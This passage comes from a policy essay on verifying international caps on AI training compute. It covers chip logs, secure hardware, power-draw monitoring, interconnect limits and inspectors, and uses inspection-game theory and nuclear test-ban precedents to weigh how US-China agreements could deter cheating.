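The number of samples needed is roughly three divided by the share of chips used for the prohibited run, so a cheater is best off training slowly on few chips. A high cap rules this out, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 290 days even on 10,000 chips, and inspectors could expect to catch it with about 300 samples at any point in that time. To enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine thousands of chips every few weeks.

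These figures assume that every chip used in the run has a log showing the run. If each chip made one log a day at a random moment, a seven-hour run would appear in the logs of only 29% of its chips, and inspectors would need about 100 samples instead of 29. Inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves, without telling the operator in advance which ones.

### What a chip can report about itself

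Shavit's logs are only as reliable as the chips that write them. Designers can give a chip a feature called secure boot, which lets it run control software only if that software has an approved digital signature. The chip can then use a secret key to sign a statement of which code it has loaded, and encrypt its data so that even the building's owner cannot read it. Nvidia offers a version of this called Confidential Computing. Inspectors could compare the signed statement with a list of permitted programs without seeing the model or its users' questions.

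Cloud companies already use these features to protect customers from each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that the gap between these features and what a treaty would need is still substantial, though narrowing. Under a treaty, the attacker would be a government that can take the chip to its own laboratory and try to extract the key. China would also have to trust reports from chips designed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust reports from Huawei's. Inspectors could scan a chip and compare it with its published design, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to check that the two match. They think chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, although owners might first have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

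The same features could enforce limits as well as verify compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes schemes in which a large training run starts only after every party has signed its approval. But a government would then need a rival's consent to do a large training run on its own computers.

### Measuring power and traffic from outside

Inspectors can measure the current a chip draws with their own instruments, so they don't have to trust the chip. Training, unlike inference, includes updates to the parameters. The speed of an update is limited mostly by the memory, so the arithmetic units are less busy during it and the current changes in a recognisable way.

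Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current in five-second stretches while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. They then disguised training in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth, which hides small training updates among ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the update itself raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days, which gives inspectors more time.

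A determined cheat would look for a disguise nobody has anticipated, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. When Kimpson alternated training with inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

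That seems very good for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean more than 100 an hour. Inspectors could instead choose to react only when many chips raise an alarm at once, since the chips in a large run work in step. At Kimpson's rate, about three chips at the site would raise a false alarm in any second, while a forbidden run on 1,000 chips should set off hundreds of alarms almost together. This works if false alarms are independent, but a software update that changed the power draw of every chip would defeat it.

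The method's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. In Kimpson's test, when training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to the detector. Both experiments used only one chip, so their conditions were very different from those in a working data centre.

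Measuring a whole site's electricity use would be cheaper and less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rise and fall that training steps cause in a site's total power draw, using simulated data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who declares work with 16-bit numbers and does hidden work with 8-bit ones. It concludes that re-running the declared work adds almost nothing to what inspectors can learn from a power meter unless they also have sensors on site.

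Inspectors could also copy the data that passes between chips and check it against the declared job. Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious device, the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which puts a secure processor beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the FlexHEG as a proposal in 2026.

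### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections between chips is an especially promising way to make large training runs impractical. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry answers to users, which are mostly text, but not the corrections that chips exchange during training.

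If each chip in a group produces 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes up four bytes, the group needs a connection of about 4 megabits per second. At that speed, sending the 100 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters would take more than two days. Exchanging results less often, as developers did when they trained models across continents, would help a cheat only a little if every exchange took that long. Long documents and images would need faster connections, but the gap between the speeds needed for producing tokens and for training is large enough to leave some room for them.

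This method reveals very little to inspectors, who check cables and switches and never need the code. According to Scher and Thiergart, it would probably require only minor changes to existing technology. But each group can still train a model by itself. A group of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days and 10^25 FLOP in about six years. Link limits therefore suit a cap of 10^25 FLOP or more, and the groups would have to shrink as chips became faster.

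### Inspectors and staff

Governments that want an agreement before these devices are ready can give inspectors more access instead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the extreme version, "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. According to the article, this should let them verify even limits on post-training and bans on letting AI do AI research by itself, which a power probe could hardly do. But a rival state's inspectors would learn most of what the company knows. Estimates of how soon verification could begin differ largely because they depend on how much secrecy governments are willing to give up.

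Anthropic is trying something similar with outside evaluators. They will get offices, badges and company laptops, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. This may show whether outsiders with such access can find out what a laboratory is doing. But China has no particular reason to trust evaluators whom an American company lets in voluntarily.

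A challenge inspection is less intrusive than keeping inspectors on site permanently, but slower. If a team took five days to arrive, 100,000 chips would already have finished a seven-hour run to 10^24 FLOP, but a run to 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would still have more than three weeks left. The team would have to secure the logs and stored files first, because an operator can clear a chip's memory in seconds. States have let rivals bring instruments into secret sites before, for example to measure nuclear test yields.

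Staff can reveal a violation that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to implement, and interviews nearly as simple, but they don't know how well either would work against a state. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and threaten them, so the actual chance might be much lower.

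### Six layers and the research they need

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. Each layer, once complete, could verify compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | State of readiness | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Some versions in commercial use | Protection against states; proof that a chip matches its design |
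| Network taps | Could be added to existing chips | The taps; a way to show that the traffic came only from the declared job |
| Power and other sensors | Could be added to existing chips | Tests for forged code and data; tamper-proof server enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Evidence of how well they work |
| Interviews | Nearly ready | Evidence of how well they work |
| National intelligence | In use | Findings that third parties can check |

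The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research on the missing pieces makes substantial progress. They want governments and philanthropists to fund that research, companies to run pilot programmes, and skilled attackers to try to break the results. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that the great majority of the methods need years of research and development. They would start early on FlexHEGs, trusted data centres, inference-only chips, and protection of models against theft.

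The chance that the six layers together would catch a violation depends on how independent they are. If each had a 50% chance and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 98%. But network taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster for analysis, and whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the same few people keep quiet. If the six layers were only as effective as three independent ones, the chance would drop to 88%.

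### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would make much of this checking unnecessary. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, about the proposal. Factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train new frontier models. States would register and monitor existing training-capable chips, and retire them as replacements arrived. Scientists could still use some of these chips for declared research at internationally controlled sites.

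In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday claim that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can verify that the other has, that a census finds nearly all existing chips, and that inspectors strictly monitor chip factories.

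Their argument rests mainly on scale. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model. To go significantly further, a cheat would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to do something else. Fithian adds that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which should reassure Americans more than it does the Chinese.

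Inference-only chips are possible because producing text requires little arithmetic. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, report that the arithmetic units of an ordinary AI chip run at less than 10% of capacity while it generates text, because they are mostly waiting for data from memory. A chip with plenty of memory and far fewer arithmetic units could therefore generate text well and train badly. But Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* notes that reading a prompt requires a lot of computing, so removing too many of those units would slow the chip's response to long documents.

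A more secure design fixes one model permanently in the chip. The Toronto company Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which contains a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim, which nobody had independently tested, that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. At the same density, the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters would need about 50 chips. Few customers want hardware that becomes obsolete with the next model. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to solve that problem because there would be no new frontier models.

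They concede that politicians may lack the patience for a long pause, that an incomplete census could ruin it, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists. Anthropic has also warned that training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. That is certainly true of a small run, but much less true of one that needs 300,000 chips.

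The harder problem is that a training run that needs 300,000 chips today will need fewer later. If inspectors can reliably find only hidden clusters of more than 10,000 chips, the pause holds until training methods become 30 times more efficient. That takes about three years if efficiency triples each year. For the pause to last a decade, efficiency would have to grow by less than about 40% a year. Progress might slow that much if researchers had far fewer chips for experiments. But hidden chips would stay useful for longer than usual, because factories would no longer be making better ones for training.

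Stopping chip production would still have an advantage over only restricting how chips are used. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, even if both sides comply at first. Stopping production would remove most of that growth and leave better algorithms as the main threat.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

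All these methods depend on distinguishing training from inference, and reinforcement learning mixes the two. One set of chips runs the model to generate attempts at tasks, while another uses those attempts to adjust the parameters and sends back each new version. Suppose that a forbidden training run uses 10,000 of an operator's million chips, and that 8,000 of them only generate attempts. If inspectors can recognise only the other 2,000, they need to sample about 1,500 chips at random for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 299 if they could recognise all 10,000.

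Shavit's snapshots work best, because the chips that generate attempts have to load each new version of the model. Their logs would contain parameters that match no approved model, so all 10,000 chips would count again. Power probes are less certain to work, because neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested reinforcement learning, and a chip generating attempts probably looks much like one answering customers.

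Slow links would hinder a run that changes the whole model. A new copy of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and would need about four and a half days to reach each group at 4 megabits per second. But a developer can leave the model as it is and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which might take only minutes to send. Inference-only chips have the same weakness. The HC1 accepts adapters although its main model is fixed, so chips like it could generate attempts for a forbidden run while a much smaller number of hidden chips did the training. Designers could remove this weakness by making chips that accept no adapters, or only approved ones, but those chips would be less useful to honest customers.

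Inspectors inside a company can use a simpler check, which is to compare the chips' output with customers' bills. If 8,000 chips spend a month producing text, there should be customers who requested it. This works less well if the operator is a government that says its customers are secret.

Checks on training don't cover the gains that users get by using more compute on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) says these gains can bring a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to frontier level. An agreement might also forbid using a permitted model for AI research, and inspectors would then have to know what people were asking the model to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that inspectors could be confident they knew this only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster, because running a model takes so few chips.

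## When breaking the limit pays

Chip registers, power probes and sampled logs give inspectors some chance of catching a violation, but not a certainty. Whether that chance is high enough to deter a government depends on what it expects to gain by cheating and what it expects to lose if caught. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspection. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, surveys the field that grew out of that work.

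### The inspection game

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A state can comply, which brings it neither gain nor loss, or cheat. If it cheats and inspectors miss the violation, it gains g. If they catch it, it loses b. With a detection chance of p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × g − p × b

This is negative, so complying is the better choice, when

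p > g / (g + b)

| Gain from an undetected breach (g) | Loss if caught (b) | Detection chance above which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 4 | 83% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 400 | 4 | 99% |

The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends only on the ratio of the gain to the penalty. If the gain is small compared with the penalty, inspectors can deter violations even if they would miss most of them.

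The formula assumes that a violator that is caught gains nothing, which is true only if the other parties stop the training run in time. A violator that has already finished the model and keeps it gains g whether or not inspectors find out, so the penalty deters it only if p × b is greater than g. With g = 1 and b = 4, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 25%. With g = 20 and b = 4, even certain detection would not deter the violator, because it would lose 4 and keep 20.

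False alarms raise the detection chance needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability α, and the state loses f from each false accusation, compliance becomes less attractive and the required detection chance rises to (g + αf) / (g + b). For g = 1, b = 4, f = 2 and a 10% false-alarm rate, it is 24% instead of 20%. Avenhaus identifies another problem. If the state always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would do better not to inspect, and then the state would do better to cheat. The solution is for the inspector to commit publicly, in advance, to inspecting and to a fixed false-alarm rate. This is a reason to write the inspection schedule and the alarm level into a compute treaty instead of letting officials decide each year whether inspections are worthwhile.

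*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected state complies as long as visits remain. But the state can count the visits, and after the last one it can cheat freely. A treaty that allowed three inspections a year could therefore leave several months with no chance of an inspection. Drafters could avoid this by having inspectors draw lots every month to decide whether to visit, with no yearly maximum.

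### If the prize looks decisive

According to an article in Lawfare, participants in the AI race believe the winner will "rule the world". Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* likewise argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. A government that believes this will put g very high. It may also put b low, since a state with an unassailable military lead has little to fear from sanctions. The required detection chance then approaches 100%, which no combination of inspection methods can guarantee. AI Frontiers compares hiding a forbidden run from inspectors inside a laboratory to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing, but the comparison only applies to sites the inspectors know about.

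The expected gain from one breach depends on both the value of the prize and the chance of getting it. If a training run had a 5% chance of producing a prize worth 400, its expected gain would be 20, and the required detection chance would be 83%, rather than the 99% required if the prize were certain.

The risk to the violator also matters. Suppose success would be worth 20 to a government, but there is a 10% chance that it loses control of the model and suffers harm of 100. The expected gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so a 67% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the government believed the risk was above 17%, it would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

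A shared belief that the technology is dangerous would therefore deter some cheating, but it may not last. As developers get better at controlling their models, or at persuading their governments that they can, a secret training run looks more valuable. Governments may also disagree about the risk from the start, and the least worried government has the strongest reason to cheat.

### A little over the limit or far over it

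A marginal violation is hard to prove, but it also buys little. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, estimated how a model's loss depends on its size and training data. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, the same quantity as log-perplexity. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, they found

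loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. If a developer divides its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the rest of the loss shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.154, so 10% more compute removes about 1.5% of it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) re-estimated the formula, and its figures give 1.7%.

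The table applies the original formula to a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

| Size of the run | Loss | Improvement over a run at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| At the cap | 1.845 | None |
| 1.1 × cap | 1.843 | 0.002 |
| 1.64 × cap | 1.834 | 0.011 |
| 10 × cap | 1.799 | 0.046 |
| 100 × cap | 1.767 | 0.079 |

By this measure, a run at ten times the cap gains about twenty times as much as a run 10% over it. The difference is similar when measured in time. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, a developer that stayed at the cap would need about a month to match the run 10% over it, and two years to match the run at ten times the cap.

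A large secret run gives inspectors more time to find it. Suppose that they have a 10% chance of discovering it in any month. A run of nine and a half months, which is what 10,000 hidden H100s would need for 10^26 FLOP, has a

1 − 0.9^9.5 ≈ 63%

chance of discovery before it ends. That would deter a government with g = 1 and b = 4, but not one with g = 20 and b = 4. To reach the 83% needed for the second government, inspectors would have to raise their monthly chance to about 17%.

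Inspectors also have to find the run early enough for the other parties to respond. If agreeing on a response and carrying it out took two months, only a discovery in the first seven and a half months would stop the run, and the chance of that is 55%. The violator can shorten the run by using more chips. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days, and inspectors would need about a 65% chance of finding it each month to have the same 63% chance of finding it before it ends. A site that large is much easier to notice, but perhaps not enough to raise the monthly chance to 65%.

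Inspectors have better odds when the violator misuses chips at a declared site. Rothenstein and Zamir, in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that the damage from a violation grows steadily until someone detects it. Training is closer to von Stengel's example of a state that steals nuclear material in stages and gets its largest reward when it has enough for a bomb. Suppose inspectors can make three surprise visits in twelve months, and any visit during an illegal month exposes the violation. A violator caught in the final month of its run loses four times the value of a finished model, and one caught earlier only has to stop. By von Stengel's formula, a one-month breach is worth 22% of the finished model's value to the violator, a three-month breach 11%, and a nine-month breach about 0.1%. These figures are probably too favourable to the inspectors, since a partly trained model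 has some value and a real visit could miss the violation.

### Why small excesses still matter

The scaling law supports treating small violations as harmless, and relying on inspectors to catch large ones, only when a developer exceeds the limit once, in pre-training. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Over the same period, post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. The law therefore describes a small and shrinking part of what these companies do, and an extra 10^24 FLOP might achieve much more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

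A developer can also exceed the limit repeatedly. The excesses accumulate if it makes each new model by training the last one further and inspectors do not add the runs together. Even if the excesses don't accumulate, a developer that is always 10% over keeps a small, permanent advantage. With a measurement error of 10%, inspectors have only a 24% chance of clearly proving one such excess. Averaging their measurements of ten runs would raise the chance to 91% if the errors were independent. An agreement should therefore let inspectors judge a developer's whole record as well as its latest run.

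Tolerating an excess also sets a precedent. If the parties accept a training run at 1.1 times the cap, the next developer can cite it and ask to exceed that level by another 10%. After seven such steps, the limit in practice is almost double the original. Export controls show how hard companies will work to stay just inside a rule. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fall just within the American limits. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a bill, the AI Overwatch Act, that would close this "threshold-gaming loophole" by automatically refusing export licences for new chips that come close to the limits. A compute agreement could similarly require developers to get approval for each run just below the cap.

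Better algorithms make each extra FLOP more useful. A run that exceeds a cap of 10^25 FLOP by 10% uses an extra 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that excess will in four years achieve what 8 × 10^25 FLOP does today. The violator's lead over a rival that has the same algorithms and stays at the cap will be no larger, because the excess is still only 10%. But if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, better algorithms will bring permitted runs closer to that level, and a small excess could be enough to cross it.

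The most serious effect of small violations is probably that they make the other party more suspicious. In the basic game, a state considers only its own gain and penalty. Suppose it also believes there is a chance s that its rival is secretly building a much stronger model, and that it would lose h if it were left behind. A successful secret run of its own would avoid that loss, so its gain from cheating rises from g to g + s × h. The table shows the effect for g = 1, b = 4 and h = 20.

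| Suspected chance that the rival is cheating | Effective gain from cheating | Detection chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | 3 | 43% |
| 25% | 6 | 60% |
| 50% | 11 | 73% |

A state that would not cheat for its own benefit might still cheat out of fear. If inspectors notice that a state has exceeded the limit by 10% but cannot prove it, its rival has reason to suspect a larger violation, and each side's precautions can then strengthen the other's suspicions. Inspections therefore have to reassure states as well as deter them, and a report of "no clear violation" based on an imprecise measurement does not reassure a rival.

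### Companies and the states behind them

A company may want to break a limit that its government wants to keep. The company gains sales from a slightly better model, while the state bears any penalty under the treaty. The company's deterrent is the chance that its own government will find the breach and act on it. If a regulator finds 60% of violations and the government punishes half of those, the company faces a 30% chance of punishment. That is enough to deter it if the penalty is four times the gain, but not if the two are equal.

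The government can raise both figures more easily than a foreign inspector could. It can demand records, search offices and prosecute managers. Rival companies will help, because each gains if the regulator stops a competitor. A tax could reduce the temptation further. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below it, and a cap on individual training runs as a safeguard against evasion. With a steep enough tax, fewer companies would train right at the limit, where measurement error causes disputes.

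These advantages disappear if the government shields the company, and the American record on chip exports suggests that governments do this even when they wrote the rules. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". The government also has a financial interest in the exports, as it takes 25% of the value of Nvidia's H200 shipments to China, according to Esposito and Sergi. In September, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that the administration had held off on tougher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. Washington had to consider that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. The November rule on renting chips was stricter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*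 says Washington could bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them robustly, but that a middle course is more likely.

China could shield its companies too, and its local officials might do so against the wishes of the central government. During the campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspection teams.

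A compute agreement should make each state responsible for every training run on its territory, whoever carried it out. Otherwise a government could benefit from a company's violation and deny involvement. But if the penalty is the same whether a government reports a violation or hides it, the government has good reason to hide it. The agreement therefore needs a lighter response for a state that finds and stops a violation itself, and a heavier one for a state that hides it.

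### Managing breaches or punishing them

Scholars of international law and politics have long disagreed about why states break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their agreements because they negotiated terms that suit them and don't want to reconsider every obligation constantly. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments' limited ability to control what happens on their territory, or delays in adapting to new rules. They recommended clarifying the text, helping governments comply and settling disputes early, and regarded sanctions as costly and rarely effective.

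George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little of states. The three measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger punishment. In the inspection game, depth raises g, so the parties have to raise b or p to match.

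How much a compute cap would require states to change depends on where it is set. William Fithian's figures imply that training GPT-6 Astra took at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips were no faster than H100s. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would therefore require little change now but might stop the next generation of models. MIRI's cap is 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI probably used several hundred times that much. It would be one of the strictest limits that states have ever accepted on a technology they consider vital.

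Downs and colleagues therefore better explain the violations that matter most. A government that assembles 10,000 undeclared chips does so deliberately, so clearer treaty wording would not stop it. Chayes and Chayes themselves accept that treaties on national security may need stricter compliance than others.

Their account fits many of the smaller breaches, though. Developers will disagree in good faith about whether to count the compute behind synthetic data or failed experiments. Few governments could find every cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days, however hard they tried, and punishing them for that would make them less willing to report what they find. A cheat can also claim to be confused or incompetent, but inspectors can partly tell the difference by how a party responds when they raise a discrepancy. An honest developer can usually produce its logs and has no reason to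 delay.

### How large a lead would be enough

The most common American objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei accepts a milder version of the argument, writing in a passage quoted by Qian that pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible, and hopes that export controls and other measures will widen it significantly over the next three to five years. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls this inconsistent with asking for China's cooperation, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*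 (2026).

Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be, none had a clear answer, and their policies implied that more was always better. She argues that the worry is more psychological than technical. Whenever a comparison of models looks reassuring, people point to China's engineers, electricity or data, although these advantages do little for frontier AI in the short term. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. If she is right, "get ahead first" has no defined threshold, so nobody could ever show that the United States had met it.

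Estimates of the American lead over China vary with the measure and the date. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites a Stanford report that found the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But the same article reports that Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model, had dropped from third in the world in July to ninth by September. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months, and Tom's Hardware thought it might grow to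 nine as the United States tightened its rules on chip rental and American companies made their models harder to copy.

The Stanford and Epoch figures conflict less than they appear to, because a small percentage difference in test scores can represent several months of work. The more recent evidence suggests that the American lead is real and growing, but it is still shorter than the time Amodei wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is seven months and the United States cannot slow down by more than its lead, it could not gain that much time by itself.

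ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown by American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn from them through distillation, published methods and sometimes theft. Lifland and colleagues make the same point. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. That alone should put the US laboratories about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets China make up about half of that lead.

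Because progress depends on multiples of compute, giving some up shortens a lead by less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, an eightfold one is worth almost ten, so American laboratories could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead. These figures are rough, since there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and Chinese companies will look for ways around new safeguards. Still, they suggest that the United States could slow down considerably before China overtook it. *America First* goes further and claims that only one country can produce a frontier model. It asks whether the United States could pace AI by itself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks that the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the worry about China is manageable.

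The argument over the lead mostly concerns slowing down alone. Under a verified cap on both countries, China could not overtake the United States by training larger models, but the level of the cap would determine whether the American lead lasted. If the cap were set at the size of the largest American run so far, China could keep training until it caught up, and the United States would lose its lead within a year or so. A cap far below both countries' best models, like the one in the MIRI draft, would largely preserve the lead, because each side could keep its existing models but not train stronger ones. China would then have less reason to sign and more reason to steal an American model, since copying its parameters would take almost no compute.

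## Numerical limits in earlier treaties

Earlier arms agreements also set numerical limits, and governments had to decide how to respond when another party approached or exceeded one. The cap on the size of nuclear tests is the closest precedent for a compute cap, because the two sides argued for more than a decade about measurement error at the limit. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the ban on medium-range missiles and the Iran nuclear deal show what happened to limits that parties exceeded, secretly or openly.

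### The 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks. According to a Soviet-side memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), they had it printed on treaty paper with the number left blank, and Nixon and Brezhnev settled the number in Moscow. The Soviet defence and nuclear ministries had wanted the treaty to allow a few much larger explosions, including one or two above a megaton. The limit was therefore a political bargain, although it stopped both countries from testing their largest warheads at full power. It took effect on 31 March 1976.

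Each side checked the other from a distance, using seismic waves. For explosions of this size, detecting a test and telling it from an earthquake were easy, and only the estimate of the yield was contentious, as *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* explains. Seismologists measured the height of the waves on a logarithmic scale, which gave them a magnitude, and then worked back to the yield:

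magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

American seismologists had fitted the constants A and B to explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits it well. The same explosion therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, put the difference at about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. The US government kept its constants secret, but a value of about 0.75 for B is common. With that value and a true difference of 0.35, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would look like 440 kilotons without a correction for the rock, and like 240 with a correction of only 0.2. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the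 government to increase its correction, and it did so several times.

Bomb designers also could not predict yields exactly. In an extreme case in 1954, the American test Bravo was more than twice as powerful as expected. The Soviet side therefore suggested a "mistakes" understanding. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the resulting agreement, under which "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, but either government could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would examine each breach for signs of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

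The understanding does not put a number on "slight", so a test at 160 kilotons and one at 200 could both qualify. It also covers only the tester's errors in predicting a yield, not the other side's errors in measuring it, which became the main subject of dispute.

### The charge of "likely" violations

Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report that accused the Soviet Union of breaking several arms agreements. On nuclear tests, the fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984) calls the evidence "ambiguous" and says the government had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion", but still finds that a number of tests were a "likely violation". Reagan repeated the finding in February 1985 in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*.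 An internal directive, *NSDD 161*, also confirmed it but acknowledged that the uncertainties remained.

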